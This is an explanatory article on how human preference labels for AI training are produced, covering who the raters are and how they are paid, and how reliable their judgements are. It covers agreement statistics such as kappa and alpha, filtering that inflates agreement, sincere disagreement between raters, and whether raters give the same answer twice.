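# Rater reliability and systematic bias in human preference labels for AI training

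## How preference labels are made and who makes them

A preference label records which of two AI-generated answers a person judged better, or what score a person gave an answer. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, buy these labels in bulk. They use the labels to train models to produce more of what people liked, and to test which of two models people prefer.

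Raters, the people paid to make these judgements, rarely work for the AI company itself. Specialist firms and online platforms recruit them in many countries, pay them very different wages and check their work. The method depends on labels that track the quality of the answers, which they may not do. A rater can click without reading, share a preference for long answers with everyone else on the project, or care about something the company doesn't. These problems can affect reliability, which means that repeating the measurement gives the same result, and validity, which means that it measures what the company wanted to know.

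### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a sourdough loaf didn't rise and asks what went wrong. The developer runs its model twice and gets two answers. Answer A uses two sentences to say that the starter is probably weak and explain how to test it. Answer B opens with sympathy and then lists eight possible causes as bullet points. One bullet wrongly recommends more salt, which slows yeast down. A rater sees the two answers side by side and picks one.

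Rating interfaces vary. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training with human feedback, covers the common designs. Anthropic's early Claude research used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favor one response. The public site Chatbot Arena added a tie button, and many products have only thumbs up and thumbs down. Almost everyone then trains on pairs reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", which discards most of this detail, including whether a rater found one response slightly better or far better.

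The developer now trains a reward model on a large pile of such records. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The link between the numbers and the choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the half-trained reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5, the gap is 1. σ(1) is about 0.73, so the prediction is that 73 raters in 100 will choose A. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same result. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

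Training then compares the prediction with the rater's choice. The penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the rater chose A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater chose B. A vote for A widens the gap between the scores in proportion to 0.27, and a vote for B narrows it in proportion to 0.73, so the two effects cancel when 73 raters in 100 pick A. For a pair that many people judged, the scores therefore settle where the predicted share matches the real one. But a reward model has to do this for thousands of different prompts and can't keep a separate tally for each, so it fits whatever features of the text predict the choice. These include correctness, but also length and a friendly opening if raters favor them.

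In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. No rater takes part at this stage, and the reward model scores far more answers than anyone could read. If raters tended to choose answers like B, the language model will also use sympathy and bullet points in replies on other subjects.

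The formula makes the strong assumption that all labels reflect one stable preference, with each answer having one true score and choices varying around it by chance. If 73% of labels favour answer A, the formula gives the same scores whether every rater mildly prefers A and would pick it about three times in four, or 73 out of 100 raters would always pick A and the other 27 would always pick B.

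Lambert goes further and argues that RLHF meets essentially none of the conditions for giving each option a single score. Economists justify such a score with a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which requires a person's choices to obey a few axioms. Lambert argues that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on how the question is framed. With complex answers they can also be circular, so that a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The single score also combines honesty, tone, length and taste. Lambert presents an argument rather than a measurement, and researchers can test how much preferences drift. The argument is hard to fault as a description of what the formula leaves out.

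Preference labels are also used to evaluate models. People see two models' answers to the same prompt, with the models' names hidden, and choose the better one. This is repeated many times. The same formula applies, except that r is now the score of a whole model instead of a single answer, so a model that wins 73% of its comparisons against a rival scores one point higher. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, built a public leaderboard from such votes. Companies also pay Arena for comparisons. Lambert cites annualized revenue of about $100 million some eight months after Arena began selling them to businesses.

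### What developers still need people for

Much training no longer involves a rater. A program can check whether code runs or whether a mathematical answer is right. It can also produce preference pairs for free. In one method Lambert describes, a developer asks a model to describe the ocean in all lowercase, asks again without that condition, and uses a few lines of code to mark the lowercase answer as "chosen". Lambert says preferences are for cases with no right answer, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder.

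Most professional work is less subjective than poetry but harder to test than code, and what AI companies ask people to do for this kind of work has changed. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, attributes the change to the shortcomings of chatbots trained on ratings, which had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable to be much use. Software was the exception because code can be tested automatically. Financial analyses and advertising copy have no such test, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write rubrics, which are long lists of criteria that good work must meet. A lawyer on such a project may spend the day listing what a good contract review contains, without ever choosing between two answers.

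People still grade answers too, including at OpenAI, the largest developer. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, uses leaked documents to describe a project in which hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily* relays the steps. A contractor reads an anonymised conversation and a summary of the user's past chats, writes down what the user was trying to do, then critiques several versions of the reply and scores each from one to seven. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

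The criteria are mostly about manner. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, raters mark down flattery, patronising tones, emojis and "AI-speak". The chatbot may say that it found information but may not claim experience "as a chef". These raters flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise check facts, so other teams probably do. A Project Lily rater could therefore give answer B on sourdough a fair mark for tone without noticing the salt.

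If machines and specialists take over the questions with checkable answers, general raters are left with questions of tone and taste, where careful people are likely to differ most. The format also increases the damage an inattentive reading can do. If OpenAI turns the scores into training pairs in the usual way, four replies scored 6, 5, 3 and 2 would yield six pairs, and one inattentive reading would spoil all six.

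### From the client to the rater

The AI developer that orders the labels signs a contract with a vendor, a company that finds and supervises raters. Lambert puts a typical contract at about $500,000, spread over several batches. The two companies refine the goals and methods as they go, and discard much of the data from the first batches. Vendors have limited supply and favour developers with large budgets and famous names. The developer and vendor also agree on written instructions for every task, which outsiders normally don't see. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, in 2022, but later deleted them.

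The vendor passes the work to raters through a platform, the software that assigns tasks, times them and records what each person earned. The feature that 科技迷M translated describes how this worked for Katya, an out-of-work content marketer. A recruiting company advertised copywriting from $45 an hour, with a link to Mercor, a San Francisco Bay Area vendor, where an AI interviewer named Melvin questioned her about her CV. Mercor then had her sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software on her laptop. She joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing sample questions, ideal answers and rubrics for reviewers to check. Each task took several hours. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client" and never told her what the project was for. The project stopped after two days. Her next assignment was to rate conversations between a chatbot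 and real users, many of them apparently Malaysians and Vietnamese practising their English, for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. The onboarding call began 45 minutes after she signed, on a Sunday evening.

Reviewers are the last people in the process, and they are often contractors themselves. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes an internal guide for contractors who check other contractors' work, including for signs that a rater used a chatbot to do the job. Vendors dismiss raters for this. A screenwriter quoted by Longreads (2026) describes waiting in line on a 24-hour Zoom call to discuss a task with a reviewer.

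Katya didn't know who the client on her project was, so she couldn't ask what it meant by a good tone, and a misunderstanding would have been hard to clear up.

### Four ways of finding raters

Not every label comes through this whole chain. Some clients hire raters directly, and some labels come from people who never get paid.

| Arrangement | Who recruits | Who sets pay and time | What the client can see of the rater |
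|---|---|---|---|
| Open task market (Mechanical Turk, Prolific) | The client, using the platform's filters | The client, within platform rules | Track record on the platform, self-reported traits, answers to test items |
| Outsourcing firm with managed staff | The firm | The firm pays the wage; tasks often arrive with a time estimate | Probably output and totals, not individuals |
| Broker of specialists (Mercor, Surge, Outlier) | The broker, often by automated interview | The broker advertises the rate; the client can change the time per task | Credentials that the broker vouches for |
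| Unpaid users who vote | Nobody; users turn up | No pay, and the voter's own time | The prompt and the vote, and little else about a stranger |

Amazon's Mechanical Turk was the model for the open market. Kauffman (2026), who worked there full time, explains in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that clients, called requesters, posted small tasks and approved workers picked them up, mostly for poor pay. The site launched in 2005 and once had more than 500,000 workers signed up. TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* reported that Amazon had set its closure for September 30, 2026. AI developers had largely stopped using it by then. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* describes them as relying on vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply vetted experts.

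Researchers still use Prolific, a similar market, and their papers describe in unusual detail what a client controls. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation* (2025), which collected privacy ratings rather than preferences, admitted only people who reported fluent English and had at least 50 past studies and a 95% approval rate. It offered a fixed £2.25 for a survey expected to take 15 minutes, or £9 an hour. The median participant took 17.4 minutes and so earned £7.75 an hour. Prolific's rules let a client reject work only when the participant fails both attention checks, and nobody did.

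Researchers can also use Prolific to approximate the commercial workforce. Because technology companies often recruit raters in the Global South, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) recruited 400 people from English-using countries there, 90% of them in Africa. Each compared 25 pairs of texts for an average of $15 an hour. These conditions only partly match commercial work, since participants in a short academic survey have no team leader or quota and don't risk losing a job.

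Managed staff at outsourcing firms are harder for outsiders to study. The best recent evidence for the United States is AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey by a union and an advocacy group of 160 data workers employed through layers of contractors. Their median wage was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Many tasks came with an "average estimated time", and only 30% of respondents were paid while they waited for tasks. A union survey of 160 people won't give representative percentages, and its respondents did many kinds of data work, including search rating. It does show that some low-paid labelling is still done in the United States.

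Brokers sell expertise, and Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, according to Bianet, a news site that interviewed two workers identified by pseudonyms. One of them, a communications specialist, worked for a broker on a contract for a leading AI lab. The client sharply cut the time allowed per task, and she got nothing for tasks that ran over. The number of people on the project tripled, and her paid work fell from twenty hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks. Two anonymous accounts can't show how common this is, but hers does show that a client can set the pace of the work even when the raters work for a broker. The screenwriter in Longreads worked on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. When raters move between projects that quickly, different people may label a dataset from one month to the next.

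Pay varies most among brokers. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article that draws partly on Fast Company, reports that Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors. According to the article, Mercor claims an average of $111 and, from its own compilation of salary data, puts the industry average at $31. People who answered advertisements for labelling in Swedish at €26 an hour report earning closer to €3. Tom's Hardware reports that Project Lily pays more than $50 an hour for work that one rater called "very rote".

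Unpaid votes come from leaderboards and products. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows a user two replies to choose between. Nobody trains these voters or gives them instructions, but they asked the question themselves and know what they wanted, while a paid rater reading a stranger's chat has to guess. Lambert lists as open questions whether labels made at work carry over to ordinary users and whether paid and volunteer raters judge alike.

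The available figures for the size of this workforce measure different things. Mercor's chief executive told Fast Company that the company has more than 100,000 specialists in its network, according to Dagens PS, while 科技迷M reports that about 30,000 work there in a given week. Surge says it has hundreds of thousands of gig workers. An internal document that Cox obtained mentions OpenAI projects with more than 10,000 contractors. Most of these figures come from companies that benefit from looking large, and none separates people who compare answers from people who write rubrics or prompts.

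Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, and about 91% of it came from developers of foundation models, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a summary of reporting by The Information. Roughly two thirds of revenue goes to the contractors. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had raised another $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion. Automatic checking has not shrunk the market for human judgement so far.

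### Three explanations for one label

If a rater in the sourdough example chose B, the long answer with the bad advice about salt, the record would read "B chosen, A rejected" without giving the rater's reason.

A rater may click without reading or hit the wrong button. These mistakes are random errors, meaning they don't consistently favour either answer. With enough labels they no longer determine which answer wins, though they do move the tally closer to an even split. One contractor told Cox about deliberately mislabelling, sometimes by picking at random and sometimes by picking the worst answer to sabotage the training, but doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters. Sabotage distorts the tally more than random picking because it always favours the worse answer. If 100 careful raters would all choose answer A, replacing ten of them with people who pick at random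 gives an expected tally of 95 to 5, while replacing the same ten with saboteurs gives 90 to 10.

The rater may instead have read both answers and mistaken length and tidy bullet points for competence, as most people on the project did. This is systematic bias, meaning error in a constant direction. Hiring a thousand more raters from the same pool won't correct it and will only make the developer more certain that B is better.

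The rater may instead have noticed the salt and chosen B anyway, reasoning that a beginner gets more from seven sound suggestions and one bad one than from a single guess. Another rater, equally careful, wants only the one likely cause. They sincerely disagree and neither has made a mistake, so the average of their labels reflects the mix of raters on the project more than the answers.

Asking everyone again a week later would identify the raters who clicked at random, because their choices would change. It would not separate bias from disagreement, since biased raters and those who sincerely disagree would both give the same label twice. Separating these requires removing the sympathy and bullet points from answer B, keeping its eight causes, and showing the edited pair to new raters. If B loses its lead, the sympathy and bullet points had produced it. Even then, a rater might reply that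 readable formatting is part of a good answer, and whether that preference counts as an error depends on what the client meant to measure.

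## Agreement between raters

The cheapest way to check a preference label is to have a second rater judge the same two answers, and people who build preference datasets usually publish how often their raters agree. These figures are hard to compare across datasets because they depend on the formula used, the answers being rated, and which labels the builders discarded before calculating agreement.

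### Correcting for luck

Raw agreement, written P_o (the "o" stands for "observed"), is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. With more than two raters, it is calculated from every pair of labels on an item. If four people judge the sourdough answers and three choose A, their four labels form six pairs, three of which match, so raw agreement on that item is 50%.

Two people who click without reading will also match about half the time. Cohen's kappa removes this head start:

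κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_e is the agreement expected by chance. It equals the product of the two raters' rates of choosing each option, summed over the options. If both raters pick the left answer half the time and the right answer half the time, P_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Raw agreement of 73% then gives a kappa of 0.23 / 0.5, or 0.46, and raw agreement of 63% gives 0.26. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

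The correction for chance is larger when both raters favor the same side. If both pick the right-hand answer 80% of the time, P_e rises to 0.68, and the same 73% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.16. The larger correction is fair if both raters habitually click on the right, but not if the better answers happened to be there.

Many raters also record how much better an answer is, for example from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Researchers often measure agreement on such scales with a quadratic-weighted kappa, which squares the distance between two labels, so a gap of three steps counts nine times as much as a gap of one. If one rater chooses "A is slightly better" and another chooses "B is slightly better", this counts as a small disagreement, even though the two labels train a reward model to prefer opposite answers.

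Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and tolerates missing labels:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between two labels on the same item. D_e is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. For an either/or choice, a match counts as 0 and a mismatch as 1. If 100 items have two labels each, with 73 matches and the labels split evenly between left and right, D_o is 0.27 and D_e is 100/199, or about 0.503. Alpha, which is 1 − D_o/D_e, is then 0.46, the same as kappa to two decimal places. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, switched from kappa to alpha when they had four labels per item, because Cohen's kappa compares only two raters.

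### Early figures

The raters for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) often disagreed with the researchers about which summary was better, and they liked summaries that copied from the source. In response, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues managed raters much more closely for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Their raters, who came from the freelance site Upwork and two labelling firms, compared two summaries of a Reddit post. These raters earned an hourly wage and stayed only if they worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

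On a subset of comparisons that contained only summaries by a single small model, these raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (standard error 4 points). The difference may be due to chance. Across the training data, raters agreed with one another 72% of the time.

The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), covers a wider range of tasks, from story writing to question answering. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a test of how sensitive they were to different groups' preferences and how well they spotted harmful text. These contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, less often than a separate group from the same vendors who took no screening test and agreed 77.3% of the time.

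In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) selected raters for Anthropic's early data by how well they wrote. They invited US workers with Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification, identified the roughly 20 who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those who held varied and sophisticated conversations with the chatbot. They guessed that people who write well also judge well, and checked the raters' choices only afterwards. On about 320 test examples, the raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor, though they suspected that the sample was unusually hard. The figure doesn't measure how often the raters agreed with one another.

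### Newer datasets

These projects trained models that are now several generations old. More recent datasets are larger, and the individual labels in some of them are public.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two datasets whose builders had released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four labels each. Its 189 raters, recruited through Prolific, spoke fluent English and were selected partly on education. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Scale AI recruited roughly 1,000 US raters for it, and three to five of them scored both answers in each pair from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated the difference between the two scores as the preference. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

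Nvidia's later figures are far higher. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) also had the HelpSteer2 raters choose directly between the answers, on a scale from −3 to 3. The raw choices had a weighted kappa of 0.489. The team then kept only the three most similar labels on each item, and dropped the item if those three lay more than two points apart. For example, if the labels were −3, −1, 2 and 3, the three most similar would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the team would drop the item. These steps raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping items whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

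Keeping only the three labels that agree best raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.878 without any change in how carefully the raters judged. If five raters answered an either/or question by tossing coins, at least three would always give the same answer, so this filter would always produce 100% agreement. The effect is less extreme on a six-point scale, but the filter still raises agreement by construction. It may be a reasonable way to choose training data, but the resulting kappa is almost useless as evidence about the raters.

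Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, used the same outlier filter on 40,476 items labelled by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for the multilingual part. The published kappa is 0.890. The team credits strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filter, and these may well have helped. But the same filter raised kappa for the HelpSteer2 choices from 0.489 to 0.843, so the HelpSteer3 raters could also have disagreed a great deal before filtering.

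| Labels | Who judged the same items | Items behind the figure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | Two raters | Training comparisons with more than one label | 72% raw |
| InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Two raters | Answers to varied prompts | 72.6% raw (screened), 77.3% raw (unscreened) |
| Helpful-and-harmless data, Bai and colleagues | A researcher and a rater | About 320 test examples | 63% raw |
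| MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues | Four raters | All pairs | 0.268 weighted κ |
| HelpSteer2 scores, Zhang and colleagues | Three to five raters | All pairs, including disputed ones | 0.389 weighted κ |
| HelpSteer2 choices, Wang and colleagues | Three to five raters | Raw labels | 0.489 weighted κ |
| HelpSteer2 choices, Wang and colleagues | Three to five raters | What remained after all filters | 0.878 weighted κ |
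| HelpSteer3 choices, Wang and colleagues | Three to five raters | What remained after the outlier filter | 0.890 weighted κ |

### Why the figures can't be ranked

Some pairs of answers are much easier to judge than others, so the last column of this table would not rank the raters by quality even if every row used the same formula and nobody had removed any labels. In the summarisation project, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the strongest raters on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same model, and the easiest were between a machine's summary and one written by a person.

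A team's agreement rate depends partly on how many of the pairs are easy. If raters agree on 85% of easy pairs and 65% of hard ones, their overall rate is 81% when four fifths of the pairs are easy and 69% when only one fifth are. HelpSteer3's answers came from 17 models, some with 2 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size) and one with 340 billion, so many pairs probably had an obvious winner. Anthropic's raters mostly compared answers from models of a single size.

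Agreement also depends on what raters are asked to judge. For *RMB* (2024), a benchmark that tests reward models, undergraduate and graduate students agreed on 70% of comparisons for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness. It is probably easier to see that one answer explains how to hurt someone than to see which of two decent answers helps more. That is a more likely reason for the gap than a change in the raters' diligence.

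Kappa can differ within one dataset because raters use the scale differently. In HelpSteer3, kappa is 0.896 for the general questions and 0.857 for the multilingual ones. Scale AI's raters labeled the general questions and gave many strong verdicts. Raters from a different vendor, Translated, labeled the multilingual questions and chose "slightly better" more often. When labels cluster near the middle of the scale, two labels picked at random are likely to be close, so the disagreement expected by chance is small and any actual disagreement lowers kappa more. By a rough calculation from the published label spreads, this effect alone is enough to explain the lower multilingual kappa.

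### The ceiling that sincere disagreement sets

Suppose every rater reads both sourdough answers with care, and 70% of them prefer A. Two raters drawn at random both choose A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both choose B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They agree 58% of the time. Better pay or closer supervision can't raise that rate unless it changes what people prefer or who does the rating. In general, if a share p of careful raters prefers one answer, agreement is

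p² + (1 − p)²

An 80% majority gives 68% agreement, and even a 90% majority gives only 82%.

The formula also shows that very different projects can have the same agreement rate. A project with 73% agreement might have careful raters who split 84% to 16% on every item. It might instead have an obvious winner on 46% of items and an even split on the rest. Or every item could have an obvious winner, with each rater picking at random about a third of the time. In that case, both raters pay attention on 46% of items and agree on all of them, and they match by luck on half of the remaining 54%, which again adds up to 73%. A client would want to clarify the task in one of these projects and replace the raters in another, but couldn't tell which to do from the agreement rate alone.

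### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues tried to distinguish differences in taste from rater error by reading the pairs on which raters disagreed. They counted a pair as diverging if raters chose different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

The share of pairs on which raters disagree depends partly on how many people judge each pair. If each rater independently had a one-in-ten chance of departing from the usual choice, a panel of three would split on 27% of pairs and a panel of four on 34%. So a dataset in which four people judge every pair will tend to show more disagreement than one in which some pairs have only three judges.

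Three of the researchers then coded the causes of disagreement in 50 diverging pairs from each dataset, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was the most common cause, in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. For example, raters split over a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a user who asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Formatting contributed in 20% of the MultiPref pairs and 32% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%, and taste in creative writing in 14% and 22%. Factual and other errors led to disagreement in 14% and 24%, usually because they were hard to spot or because raters differed on how much they mattered. In MultiPref, 20% of the pairs involved two refusals that differed in manner, such as one that lectured the user and one that simply declined.

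Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than mistakes. Their reading is plausible, and it complicates the usual complaint that raters like long answers. Raters may prefer longer answers on average but still disagree a good deal about when an answer is too long.

The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, though. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text and didn't ask the raters. Almost any two chatbot answers differ in length or layout, so someone looking for a cause will find one even where a rater clicked the wrong button. A fairer test would have applied the same coding to pairs on which all raters agreed, to see whether differences in length were any rarer there. Agreement between the coders was also limited, with a kappa of only 0.59 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other. The conclusion does have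 some support, since raters strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Mild indifference can't explain those disagreements, but random clicking still could.

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained with standard methods did not capture this disagreement. They tested whether a small gap between a model's scores for two responses identified the pairs that had strongly divided raters. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on this test, where guessing would have scored 0.5.

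### How the question and the screen change agreement

Developers often ask people to choose between two answers instead of scoring each one because they expect choosing to be easier. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared the two formats with 33 students in a graduate computer science course, using 720 items from Anthropic's data. Each student rated answers one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose between the same answers in pairs. Two students judged each item. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the choices when these included strength of preference. After the researchers converted the ratings into choices as well, the figures were 0.38 and 0.40, so neither format had a clear advantage.

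Only about a quarter of the items that badly divided the students in one format also did so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the format than on the items. Their design can't quite support that, because no student did the same format twice. Some of the change may be variation in the students' judgements that would have appeared even if the format had stayed the same.

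HelpSteer2 reports a raw kappa of 0.489 for direct choices and 0.389 for preferences derived from scores. This suggests that raters may agree slightly more when they choose directly, but the comparison is loose because the two figures use different scales and may not cover exactly the same pairs.

Splitting a question in two can raise agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. If choices were evenly split, those rates correspond to kappas of about 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23. A single preference requires each rater to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and careful people can weigh that differently. Separate questions leave that decision to the developer without resolving the disagreement.

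High agreement can make a yes-or-no question look more reliable than it is. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), two raters judged each of 119 examples. They agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. Their agreement score on which answer was better was 0.72, with half a point given when only one of them called a tie. If both raters had accepted 80% of the answers, they would have agreed on acceptability 68% of the time by chance, and kappa would be 0.5.

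Two raters who see no difference between two answers always agree if they have a tie button, and agree half the time if they don't. Wang and colleagues left the button out when collecting HelpSteer2's direct choices, to make raters look harder for small differences. Raters may well have looked harder, but their average still rounded to zero on 22% of items.

The only direct test of the annotation interface is small. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) tested a new interface on six trained raters at Google who had helped design it. It let them highlight matching words in an article and its summaries. Average kappa between the raters fell from 0.59 with the old interface to 0.46 with the new one. But they had used the old interface for six months, and the new one also changed the task from picking the best of five summaries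 to ranking as many of the best as they liked. Kappa recovered to 0.52 on the last 100 items, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of the drop. All six raters praised the highlighting tool, including one who never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that people who depend on a job may feel obliged to praise their employer's software.

### From agreement to quality

The argument that agreement proves quality rests on the sound idea that independent raters who keep reaching the same verdict must be responding to something in the answers. Two people tossing coins won't match on 90% of a large, unselected set of items, so agreement at that level makes widespread random clicking very unlikely.

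Agreement between raters doesn't show that they responded to the right thing. Raters who always chose the longer answer without reading either one would have a perfect kappa of 1, provided the longer answer appeared on each side equally often. Shared mistakes also occur in real data. Bai and colleagues told raters that lying isn't helpful, yet the raters often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Two raters who both trust a dead link agree, and their labels reward the chatbot for making it up.

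The argument also fails when somebody has picked the items because raters agreed on them. *RMB* includes a "golden set" of comparisons on which all three raters chose the same answer, so their agreement on that set is 100% by definition. *RMB* uses the set to test automatic judges, but a judge that does well on these clearest cases may do much worse where raters disagree.

Low agreement does not reliably show that raters were careless. The researchers in the summarisation project had written the instructions and had good reason to read closely, yet they agreed only about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons. When they discussed comparisons, the rate rose to about 95%. They may have agreed more partly because some pointed out details that others had missed, and partly because some gave way.

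In their summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out raters with lower agreement didn't help the reward model, and that most attempts to filter the data made it less accurate. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, similarly found that training only on high-agreement examples brought no meaningful improvement when simulated bodies learned to stand, walk and run. The summarisation result is more relevant here because movement is so different from conversation. In the summarisation project, the majority choice of three raters matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. The team still collected only one label for most comparisons because it preferred to label more comparisons.

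## Whether a rater gives the same answer twice

Two raters who disagree about the sourdough answers may want different things from a chatbot, or they may have no firm view and answer differently from day to day. Showing each rater the same pair again a week later helps tell these cases apart. A rater's self-consistency is how often they give the same label to the same item on two occasions.

Agreement between raters doesn't show whether each rater would give the same answer twice. If 70% of labels on a pair favor answer A, it could be that 70 of 100 raters always choose A and the other 30 always choose B, or that all 100 choose A 70% of the time. Two raters agree 58% of the time in both cases, but a rater asked twice gives the same answer every time in the first case and only 58% of the time in the second. The difference matters because a developer could build a separate chatbot for each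 group if raters' preferences are stable, but there are no such groups if each rater's choice changes from day to day.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes monitoring individual raters by showing them some items twice. It assumes that a fully committed rater will rarely change an answer, but few researchers have tested this on preference labels.

### Choosing again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small direct test. Its raters came from Prolific, earned $14 an hour and compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal details about the rater. Three days later, ten raters judged 75 pairs again with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68%). The rate was 74% (34 of 46) where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% (17 of 29) where they had called it slightly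 better.

These figures are rough because, with 75 comparisons, the margin of error is at least 11 points either way. The difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Raters could also answer "about the same", so a small shift from "slightly better" to a tie counts as a changed answer. On the other hand, these raters had asked the questions themselves and knew what they wanted, while a paid rater reading a stranger's chat knows less about what the user wanted. The researchers had also picked pairs whose answers differed in substance.

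Leaving ties aside, at least two kinds of rater would give the same answer twice 68% of the time. One reads everything but picks the response they favor in each pair only 80% of the time. Another has fixed tastes but reads carefully only 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random.

Inconsistent raters also limit how accurately any reward model can predict their choices. If raters choose the favored answer 85% of the time on every pair, they repeat about 74% of their choices, and a model that always predicts the favored answer is right 85% of the time. No model could do better with raters who repeat themselves this often. The team tested its own reward model only on strong preferences because raters had repeated the slight ones unreliably. The model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences correctly.

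Other repeat studies use different kinds of label. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two answers were, rather than which was better. They saw some pairs again later with the order reversed, and the paper reports high stability. Reversing the order helps because a rater who always clicks on the left would otherwise look perfectly consistent. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) presented people with the same moral scenarios repeatedly, because surveys meant to guide AI systems typically ask only once and can't detect a passing mood.

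A rater who changes a label may have learned something since giving the first one, so the new label isn't always worse. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studies how raters' competence developed by comparing the labels they gave to the same texts before and after a main round of work.

### Answers with no opinion behind them

For sixty years, survey researchers have studied how people's answers to the same question change. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly related on several issues. Many people apparently gave answers without having an opinion (known as non-attitudes), perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

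In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic described a different case, the constructed preference, which is an opinion that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. People may choose one gamble over another yet put a higher price on the one they rejected. They also respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, which are equivalent. The considerations they weigh are real, but they think of different ones when the question is worded differently or asked on another day.

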